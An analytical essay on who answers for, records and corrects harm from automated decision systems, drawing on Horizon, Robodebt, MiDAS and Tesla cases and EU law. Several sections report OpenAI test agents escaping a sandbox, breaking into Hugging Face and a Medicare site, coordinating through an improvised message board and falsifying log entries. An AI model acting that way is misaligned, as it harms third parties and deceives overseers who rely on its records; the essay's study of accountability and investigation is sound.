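A company that runs a system it built has no customer to pass responsibility to. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dickinson Wright quotes its explanation: "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has since sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, arguing that the company can't avoid the consequences by claiming that an AI did it. OpenAI is contesting the suit, pointing to its published technical report and its decisions to slow development and hold back a model that didn't meet its safety standards.

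OpenAI has given an explanation but disputes that it is liable. A company whose systems have been damaged may want more than a report. Dickinson Wright notes that American computer-crime laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agents were doing. A negligence claim would not require proof of intent or knowledge.

### Whom managers would hold responsible

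People in organisations that use these systems often disagree about who should answer for an error. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports the results of a survey in which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should be responsible when an AI agent makes a serious mistake.

| Who should answer | Approximate share |
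|---|---|
| The employee using the agent | One quarter |
| That employee's manager | One quarter |
| The company's risk team | One quarter |
| The AI vendor | 10% |
| Not sure | 10% |

About three quarters of respondents chose someone inside the company that uses the system, and only a tenth chose the vendor. Entrepreneur presents this as a failure to agree, but while respondents were divided over which individual or department should answer, they largely agreed on which firm should. Their answer is close to what the vendors' contracts provide. Managers may have named their own colleagues because they know who those colleagues are and have only a vague idea of what the vendor could have done, so their agreement doesn't make the answer right.

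UAI Notícias' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an earlier survey, for which a polling firm questioned 1,001 senior IT executives at large American organisations in May 2026. Three in four expected their IT leaders to be held responsible if an AI agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer, more than double the share who would blame the vendor. Yet six in ten agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the agents their organisation used. These executives may be in something like Elish's moral crumple zone, although they have far more power than a caseworker to find out what is running and switch it off. Workato, which commissioned the survey, sells software for controlling AI agents and so benefits if executives are worried.

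Nearly a quarter of the executives said their company would publicly blame the AI vendor after a serious incident, and more than a third said it would try to deal with the matter quietly. Someone in the claimant's position could therefore hear that the vendor was at fault, or hear nothing, while the agency privately held its own head of IT responsible.

Many companies have not considered the question. Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the Wharton study, said that when he asked senior leaders who would be responsible, they most often replied that they had never thought about it, according to *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. According to the same report, 48 per cent of the managers surveyed let AI do work that a person must approve before it takes effect. At those companies, the reviewer's name will be on the approval. Their vendors' lawyers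 decided what the vendors would be responsible for before the first customer signed up.

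## Who must preserve the evidence?

However the contract divides responsibility, the claimant's lawyer can prove very little without records, and the vendor and the agency hold nearly all of them. An investigator would need seven things to reconstruct the decision that stopped her payments.

| Record | In the claimant's case | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Both women's payroll entries as they stood that day | The vendor or its data supplier |
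| System version | The matching rule, and the score needed to raise a flag | The vendor |
| Output | The score and the words "undeclared earnings" | Both |
| What the reviewer saw | Everything on his screen when he clicked | Whichever of them runs the screen |
| Time taken | The minutes between opening the flag and approving it | Whichever of them runs the screen |
| What the reviewer did | Whether he opened the claim file, and which button he clicked | The agency |
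| What passed between the firms | The message carrying the flag, as sent and as received | Often nobody |

The time a reviewer spends on a decision is easy to leave out of the record, but it may be the only evidence of whether anyone really checked. Without Cigna's internal records, reporters could not have shown how little time its doctors spent on each denial.

Asking the system for an explanation later is a poor substitute for keeping records. According to an opinion article in the Observer, a language model asked why it gave an answer will produce a plausible account that can misrepresent what led to the answer. The article recommends instead recording what the customer asked, what data the model used, what it sent and what actions it took.

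### Two complete logs and a lost warning

Suppose the vendor's software marks a match as weak because the payroll record has no postcode. The caseworker never sees the warning. Later, both firms produce their logs.

| Time | Vendor's log | Agency's log |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Name and birth date match; postcode blank | |
| 02:11 | Match marked "weak"; score 91; flag sent | |
| 02:12 | | Flag stored; score 91; reason "undeclared earnings" |
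| 09:14 | | Caseworker opens the flag |
| 09:18 | | Caseworker approves the flag; payments stop |

Nobody can tell from the two logs whether the vendor's software left the warning out or the agency's software dropped it because the caseworker's screen had no space for it. Each firm can honestly say that it logged everything its own system did, but the vendor's log doesn't show whether the outgoing message included the warning, and the agency's log shows only what the agency stored, not what it received.

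The technical remedy is simple. Both firms keep the exact message under the same reference number, and the agency's system sends back a receipt for what it received. The Observer article argues that incentives are a bigger obstacle than engineering, because a record that traces the handoff also shows who is to blame. It predicts that demand will come from the businesses that bear the liability, and notes that aviation got its maintenance records because insurers and buyers required them. The benefits agency, unlike the claimant, could insist on such a record before it signs the contract.

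### Flight recorders and chained logs

Robot ethics researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box" like an aircraft's flight recorder. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), the box would continuously record what the robot senses, the commands it sends to its moving parts, its internal state and its high-level decisions, each with the date and time. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) also includes the human operator's behaviour in the record, which is essential at a checkpoint.

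Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested the idea with a staged accident. Volunteers acted out the accident, one of them wearing a powered upper-body exoskeleton. Other volunteers then interviewed the victim and witnesses and compared their testimony with the box's data to establish what had happened, why, and how to prevent it. An exercise like this can test the procedure, but not whether a company facing a lawsuit would hand over the box.

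These recorders also have limited storage and overwrite their oldest data. *Robot Accident Investigation* gives 17 to 25 hours as typical for an aircraft, and as little as 30 seconds for a car. That is enough for a crash, because people notice it at once. But the claimant learns of the error only when she can't pay her rent, and may then not complain for weeks. A recorder for benefit decisions would therefore have to keep its data at least until the deadline for an appeal had passed. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) left open what an ethical black box should record, over what period, and how to protect people's privacy.

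A different technique guards against tampering. A hash function turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint. Changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find another text with the same one. In a hash-chained log, each entry also contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. If eᵢ is the content of entry i and H is the hash function, the fingerprint of entry i is

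hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

The fingerprints in this example are invented, and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Event | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14 Flag opened | None | 4c1e |
| 2 | 09:18 Flag approved, claim file not opened | 4c1e | b072 |
| 3 | 09:19 Payments stopped | b072 | 93da |

Suppose a manager later changes entry 2 to read "claim file opened". Its fingerprint becomes e5f8, which doesn't match the b072 in entry 3. If he updates entry 3 to match, its fingerprint changes too. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every fingerprint from entry 2 onwards, so an outsider, such as an auditor, has to keep a copy of the latest one. If the auditor holds 93da and the log now ends in a different fingerprint, somebody has altered it.

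The chain can't reveal what nobody recorded. If the software never logged whether the caseworker opened the claim file, the chain won't show whether they did, even though every fingerprint will match. The chain also doesn't detect an entry that was false when the system wrote it.

### What Fujitsu held and the Post Office did not disclose

The Horizon scandal in Britain is the best-known case of people losing in court because someone else held the evidence. The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system, in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of these branches, while Fujitsu supplied and operated the system. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing, and Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted.

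Fujitsu kept an archive of each branch's transactions and a list of known errors. A subpostmaster could see little beyond the branch's own terminal and printouts. The Post Office could request extracts from the archive, but under its contract it had to pay more if it exceeded an annual limit. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal reviewed a group of convictions and found that in many of the cases prosecutors had never obtained this data. The court also discussed a 2013 written warning in which a barrister advising the Post Office reported an instruction to shred the minutes of a meeting about Horizon's problems.

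Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer-produced document in a criminal trial had to prove that the computer had been working properly, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. When the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, consulted on dropping the earlier requirement in 1995, the Post Office replied that it was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*.

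A defendant can rebut the presumption only with evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* explains that the Post Office knew of faults that a subpostmaster could not have noticed, and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. It cites the barrister Paul Marshall, who argues that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are visible to the user.

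The Ministry of Justice blames the wrongful convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that a different presumption could not stop a party from misleading the court. It also warns that trials might take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, since a fraud case can involve thousands of digital documents. These points are fair for text messages and emails, but less persuasive for accounting software whose output is the main evidence that a crime took place. Had the Post Office needed to prove that Horizon worked, it would have had a reason to ask Fujitsu for the archive and the error list. The ministry accepts that a change could put more of the burden on the party supplying the evidence. Probable Futures, an academic project that responded to the ministry's consultation, proposed separate levels of scrutiny for complex probabilistic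 systems, semi-automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules.

Reform has been slow. The ministry called for evidence in January 2025. A proposed amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), sought to restore the old rule. In March 2026 one of its supporters, Lord Arbuthnot, told the House of Lords that after meeting the minister he expected her to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run trials, rather than legislation. He complained that this would leave the presumption in place. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how a person could contest a computer's error without proper access to the system that made it.

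The evidence in some older cases may no longer exist. Some Post Office branches used a system called Capture between 1992 and 2000. Lord Beamish told the Lords that when he first raised the matter, the Post Office had no information about Capture, and campaigners had to piece the details together. The Post Office was nevertheless opposing the first Capture appeal, brought on behalf of a woman who had died. Lloyd reports that in October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into the software used before Horizon.

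### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it.

Within minutes, the car sent a package of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. When the victims' lawyers asked for the data, Tesla said it could not find it. An expert working for them later recovered the data from the car's computer, and Tesla then found the upload on its servers. The lawyers accused Tesla of hiding evidence, while Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

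In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, but the trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict. After the crash in Tempe, only the safety driver was convicted, though criminal courts require much stronger proof than civil courts.

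Nobody can know how the jury would have decided without the data, but the car's design left Tesla with the only intact copy. The other side learned what it contained only because the deletion was incomplete. If the car had kept a receipt for the upload, including its fingerprint, Tesla could not reasonably have denied having the data, and the other side's lawyers would have known exactly what to ask for.

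### When the firm under investigation holds the records

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment. OpenAI did not learn of its agents' role until a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Its *Incident Technical Report* shows how the two firms' records revealed that they were investigating the same event. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. On 20 July, while following up an alert about its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the attack, and that it had found one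 of OpenAI's server names in its investigation.

OpenAI had some important evidence much earlier, before the breach. On 27 June its staff traced an alert to agents using an internal software store as an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the store offline and preserved its contents. The managers in charge of incident response, who could have acted on this evidence, did not yet know of the message board or understand its significance, and testing resumed on 7 July.

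OpenAI then asked three outsiders to investigate how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

| Matter | What they agreed or received |
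|---|---|
| Questions | Seven about the agents, one of them added at OpenAI's request; nothing on safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, as defined by OpenAI |
| Access | Six days on site and data supplied by OpenAI; no direct access to its infrastructure, and no use of the main model involved |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Money | No fee, but free use of an OpenAI model, worth about $400,000 |

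The investigators tested, as far as they could, whether the data was complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later received 1,196, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. They then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, although gaps in the transcripts reduced their coverage to a little over 90 per cent. The same method would work in a benefits office, where an auditor could pick flags from the agency's files and ask the vendor for the log entry behind each one.

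In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent had falsified entries to disguise what it did. The false entries that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would have preserved every false entry. The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on an OpenAI model to analyse it, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the model made errors and that they might not have noticed if it had deceived them.

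*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* calls the investigation an excellent precedent. OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, and it invited them back twice. They report that, apart from the removals noted in the text, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. One noted removal concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. A reader who commented on the forum copy was less impressed, and wanted OpenAI to allow the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, or lawmakers to require it after serious incidents. The board can legally demand records and decides for itself what to investigate and publish.

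The comparison is reasonable. The investigation gives detailed evidence of what the agents did, but very little on whether managers should have stopped the tests in June, which was outside its scope. On that question, the public has only OpenAI's own account, in which the company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Forlini adds that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions the company gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's report contains much more technical evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants root cause investigations, which could take weeks or months, to cover the causes in training and whether the developer's remedies would work.

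### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides the duty to keep logs between the provider and the deployer. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 12 will require those systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 will require the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) will require the same of the deployer. An agency that rents software running on the provider's computers may therefore have few logs to keep.

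High-risk systems include AI that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits. But a fixed rule that compares names and birth dates may not count as AI under the Act, in which case the vendor in the claimant's case would have none of these duties. Article 12 also leaves the contents of the log fairly open, listing minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Their logs must record the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A similar list would work well for benefit flags.

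Six months is also short. Nick van Terheyden needed longer than that to overturn Cigna's denial, and many subpostmasters needed more than a decade to clear their names.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, addresses the imbalance of evidence more directly. Under Article 9, an injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must take trade secrets into account. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

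This is almost the reverse of the English presumption about computers, and it would give a firm in Tesla's position a strong reason to search its servers properly. However, the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so the benefits claimant who has lost only money could not use it.

In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the civil procedure rules applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records that it should have preserved for litigation, and the lost records cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to make up for it. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it. But the duty to preserve records begins only when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable,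 so a vendor that deletes all its logs after thirty days, before anyone complains, usually has not breached it.

### Privacy and cost

Keeping everything forever would do harm too. The log of the claimant's case contains the earnings of another woman uninvolved in the dispute. It also records how quickly the caseworker works, which a manager could use to push him to go faster. European data protection law generally forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it, and Article 26(6) makes the deployer's duty to keep logs subject to such rules.

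Storage is cheap. If the messages and screenshot for each flag take up 500 kilobytes, a caseworker who reviews 25,000 flags a year generates only 12.5 gigabytes of records. Finding and understanding the right records costs much more, as the $400,000 of computing for the Hugging Face investigation suggests. An agency can reduce the intrusion and the cost by keeping full records only for decisions that go against the claimant, limiting who may open them, and barring managers from using them to set speed targets.

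The full record should last until the deadline for an appeal has passed. If the claimant complains before then, both firms need to suspend deletion of the records in her case, including the vendor's test results and the version of the rule that flagged her. The agency has to send the complaint to the vendor the same day, because otherwise the vendor's software will delete its half of the record on schedule.

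## Who must correct an error once it is known?

When the claimant's complaint reaches the agency, a full correction takes five steps, including restarting her payments. No single party can do all of them.

| Step | In the claimant's case | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | Realise that the earnings belong to another woman | The claimant at once; the agency or the vendor only by checking a second record |
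| Stop further harm | Suspend cuts that rest on a name and birth date alone | The agency, or the vendor if it can switch the rule off |
| Reverse the decision | Restart her payments, pay the arrears and cover her losses | The agency |
| Find others affected | Trace everyone who lost money through the same kind of match | Both together: the vendor can list the flags, and the agency knows whose payments stopped |
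| Fix the cause | Change the matching rule and give notice before a cut | The vendor for the rule, the agency for the notice |

The claimant usually has to notice the error because a wrongful benefit cut looks like a success to everyone else. The agency records a saving, the vendor counts the flag as confirmed, and the caseworker never hears what happened to the family.

Relying on complaints also hides the size of the problem. In the earlier calculation with invented figures, a single reviewer left 280 families a year wrongly cut off. If one family in twenty appealed, the rate Cigna expected from its patients, the agency would hear from 14. A manager could easily treat those as 14 isolated errors and never look for the other 266 families.

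### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to raise A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* explains that the Department of Human Services had proposed the scheme to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023.

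The scheme relied on income averaging. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. The department divided the year's earnings by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Suppose also a simplified benefit of $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100.

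| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | 13 × $450 = $5,850 |

She declared her income correctly and owes nothing, but the department calculates that she owes $5,850. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and many people claim benefits because their earnings have stopped.

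Before Robodebt, staff had investigated such mismatches and could ask an employer for pay records. The scheme removed most of that work. The department wrote to the recipient about the mismatch, and if she didn't supply her fortnightly pay details, it used the average instead. She might need payslips from a job she had left five years earlier. Like the subpostmasters accused over Horizon, she had to disprove the debt, although nobody had established that she owed it. Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes the commission's verdict that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

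Officials had warnings before the scheme began. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, expressed reservations in 2014 about putting the proposal forward without testing. That November, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. In January 2015 Human Services, which was preparing to use averaging, sent its minister a brief that raised a possible need to change the law.

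The commission found something worse than poor communication between departments. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes describes "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light. A clearer division of duties would not have been enough, because some of the people who knew about the problem wanted to hide it.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in numerous decisions and that several oversight bodies held inquiries, while the scheme continued until 2019. A tribunal ruling could reverse one recipient's debt but did not bind the department in anyone else's case, so the department could cancel that debt and keep sending the same letter to other people.

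In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. The next year it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging, according to a summary of the royal commission's report by Australia's financial regulator (APRA, 2024). The settlement included A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after evidence from the commission led the claimants to reopen the case.

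The causes have proved harder to fix. The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government and a body to monitor them. In the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* on artificial intelligence, a Senate committee was still urging the government to adopt both. In 2025, auditors found that Services Australia, which now runs these benefits, had not fully implemented the commission's recommendations on data matching, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

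### Michigan's MiDAS

Robodebt was entirely the government's own scheme, but Michigan's unemployment agency had a vendor. In October 2013 the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had obtained unemployment pay by fraud. It also ran the system on claims up to six years old.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports the state's admission that 93 per cent of the fraud findings that no person reviewed were wrong. The state also confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings made by August 2015 were false. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency was working through about 28,000 cases and had reversed 47.5 per cent of those it reviewed that year.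 The 93 and 47.5 per cent rates come from different reviews, so both can be right.

The agency could have learned this from its own appeals. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found in 2016 that only 8 per cent of appeals had upheld the fraud finding. Innocent people have more reason to appeal, so the error rate among everyone else was probably lower. But an agency that loses 92 per cent of its appeals ought to look at the people who didn't appeal. The auditor also found that the agency's failure to notify people properly had left them unable to appeal in time, so many of those who didn't appeal may not have had the chance. Each time the agency lost an appeal, someone there knew of an error and could have asked how many others there were. A wider review came only after claimants had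 gone to court, and the settlement of a federal lawsuit then bound the agency to it, as Bridge Michigan reported.

Repayment took much longer. The state had seized pay and tax refunds, and a group of claimants sued in 2015 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, according to the AI Incident Database. The state denied owing them damages until Michigan's Supreme Court ruled against it in 2022. That October the state agreed to pay $20 million, though Michigan Public (2022) reported that the settlement excluded people whose money the state had first taken before a certain date. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reported a wait of nearly nine years.

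The system's developer, FAST Enterprises of Colorado, faced lighter consequences. Four claimants sued FAST and another contractor, CSG, and settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. The state kept renewing FAST's contract each year, once for $4.28 million. During the pandemic it asked FAST for more than 150 changes to the program, and an official told Bridge Michigan that the state was not well placed to replace the firm. In December 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was still promising to replace its "antiquated" technology, according to its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023).

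None of this excuses the agency, which had let the software issue accusations without a human check and could have stopped that by itself. But changing the program, like applying the software patch, required both the firm that writes the code and the customer that runs it, and the agency had no other supplier.

### Eighty-three days before a warning

People accused under Robodebt or MiDAS knew that someone was demanding money from them. In 2026 Services Australia was itself the injured party, but it did not know this for almost three months.

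In an internal test, OpenAI asked one of its AI agents to research medical spending. The agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November to reconstruct what happened next.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days after the breach |
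|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past tests | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the site offline | 88 |
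| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

OpenAI knew by 12 August at the latest, and it told nobody at Services Australia for the next 29 days. The deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

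The breach itself did little damage. OpenAI said its agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records. However, the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and anyone else who found that weakness could have used it until the site went offline.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, began with an apology at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that without the email, Services Australia might never have discovered the breach.

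A firm can reasonably wait for the facts before accepting blame, but not before giving a warning. Services Australia needed to know only where the weakness was, and its own staff then confirmed it within five days. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and warning them too early could waste their time with false alarms. That risk might justify a few days of checking, but hardly a month followed by an email to a public inbox.

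The agency was not quick either. Its staff took a day and a half to open the email and rated the incident as low impact. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports an audit which found that in 117 of 165 cases (71 per cent), Services Australia took at least 50 days after becoming aware of a data breach to tell the privacy regulator. Those cases involved personal data and a formal assessment, so the comparison is rough, but OpenAI's 29 days would have been faster than the agency usually was.

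On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach but did not publish the review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, which asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit. Ministers went further. Companies will have to report such incidents immediately, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027. Until then, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* points out, AI companies decide for themselves whether to disclose.

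Nobody has faced charges. Australia's federal police said they had not opened a criminal investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties under the planned rules. That seems sensible, because OpenAI found this breach by searching its own records, and companies have a reason not to search if they expect to be punished for what they find.

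### Able to correct, and willing to

Michigan depended on its vendor to change the program, and Services Australia depended on OpenAI to learn that anything was wrong. Hopkins and colleagues analyse this dependence in general. They call the four remedies recourse (halting the harm), repair, reparation and prevention. Any remedy must be technically and legally achievable, and the parties whose cooperation it needs must agree to it or have no choice.

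Their hypothetical example is a hospital that uses software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software reads patients' electronic records, which include doctors' speech transcribed by a separate program. An update makes the transcription better on average but worse at some medical terms spoken in certain accents. The sepsis predictions then get worse, doctors respond more slowly to some high-risk patients, and several hospitals drop the sepsis product. Its maker may not know that another firm's update caused the trouble. The transcription firm may not know either, and has little reason to find out.

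Hopkins and colleagues ask how the remedies would change with the structure of the market.

| Who owns what | What becomes easier | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| One firm owns the whole chain | Repair, because it controls every part | Compensation, because it can blame the hospital's set-up and the hospital can't easily leave |
| One firm owns both AI products, another the records system | Spotting a harmful update, because the records firm sees the effects of both | Dropping the faulty product, if the firm sells the two as a bundle |
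| Separate firms compete | Switching supplier, and getting a refund or discount | Finding the cause, because a new sepsis product may use the same transcription program |

The analysis rests on an imagined case, so it can't establish how often firms behave this way, but the distinction between achievability and agreement is still useful. In Robodebt, the government controlled the whole process and could have stopped averaging at any time, so correction was achievable for more than four years before enough people agreed to it. Recognising the harm and finding other victims were the steps that went worst in Australia and Michigan. Hopkins and colleagues treat the first as a precondition of redress rather than a form of it, and they have no separate category for the second.

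### What the law assigns

European law assigns several of these steps to a particular party. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does this by giving the affected person a right, and the AI Act does it mostly by placing duties on the vendor.

| Provision | What it requires | What it leaves unassigned |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions with serious effects, usually with a right to human review and to contest the result | Noticing the error, and checking anyone else's case |
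| AI Act, Article 20 | The vendor must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that it has reason to think breaks the Act, and tell deployers | Reversing decisions that deployers have already made |
| AI Act, Article 72 | The vendor must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life | Recognising which complaints point to a fault in the system |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The vendor must report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of it | Telling the person harmed |

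Article 22 applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing". An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them. In the first two cases, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. A benefits agency would more likely rely on a law, which must contain its own safeguards.

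The agency would probably reply that its decision was not solely automated because a caseworker approved it. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that defence in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The claimant could argue that a caseworker who approves nearly every flag relies on the system in the same way. Even if she wins that argument, she has to start the process herself, and Article 22 does not require the agency to restart her payments while she waits.

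The AI Act's duties will bind the vendor only once the rules for high-risk systems apply, and only if its matching rule counts as AI. Article 20 requires correction only when a system does not comply with the Act, so it requires none when a compliant system makes an occasional mistake, as in the freak mix-up. Even where the article applies, the vendor could meet its obligation by repairing the rule and informing the agency while the families already cut off were still waiting for their money.

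Monitoring under Article 72 depends heavily on what the agency passes on, because the agency receives the complaints. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system and inform the vendor where relevant. If the agency has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also tell the authorities and suspend use. These duties help only if someone at the agency recognises that a complaint about one woman's rent is also evidence about the software.

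Reporting under Article 73 covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. A wrongly stopped benefit would have to qualify as a breach of those duties, and the agency and the vendor could argue at length about whether it did. The report would go to a regulator, which might order changes.

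None of these four articles requires anyone to search for the other families who lost their payments through the same kind of match. If the vendor still has a list of the flags based only on a name and birth date, the agency could do this search in an afternoon.

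## Can the duties be assigned to named parties in advance?

Nobody will search for the other families unless it is their job. Several laws and proposals therefore assign each duty to a particular party before anything goes wrong. A party that neglects its duty is then at fault, even if someone else caused the harm.

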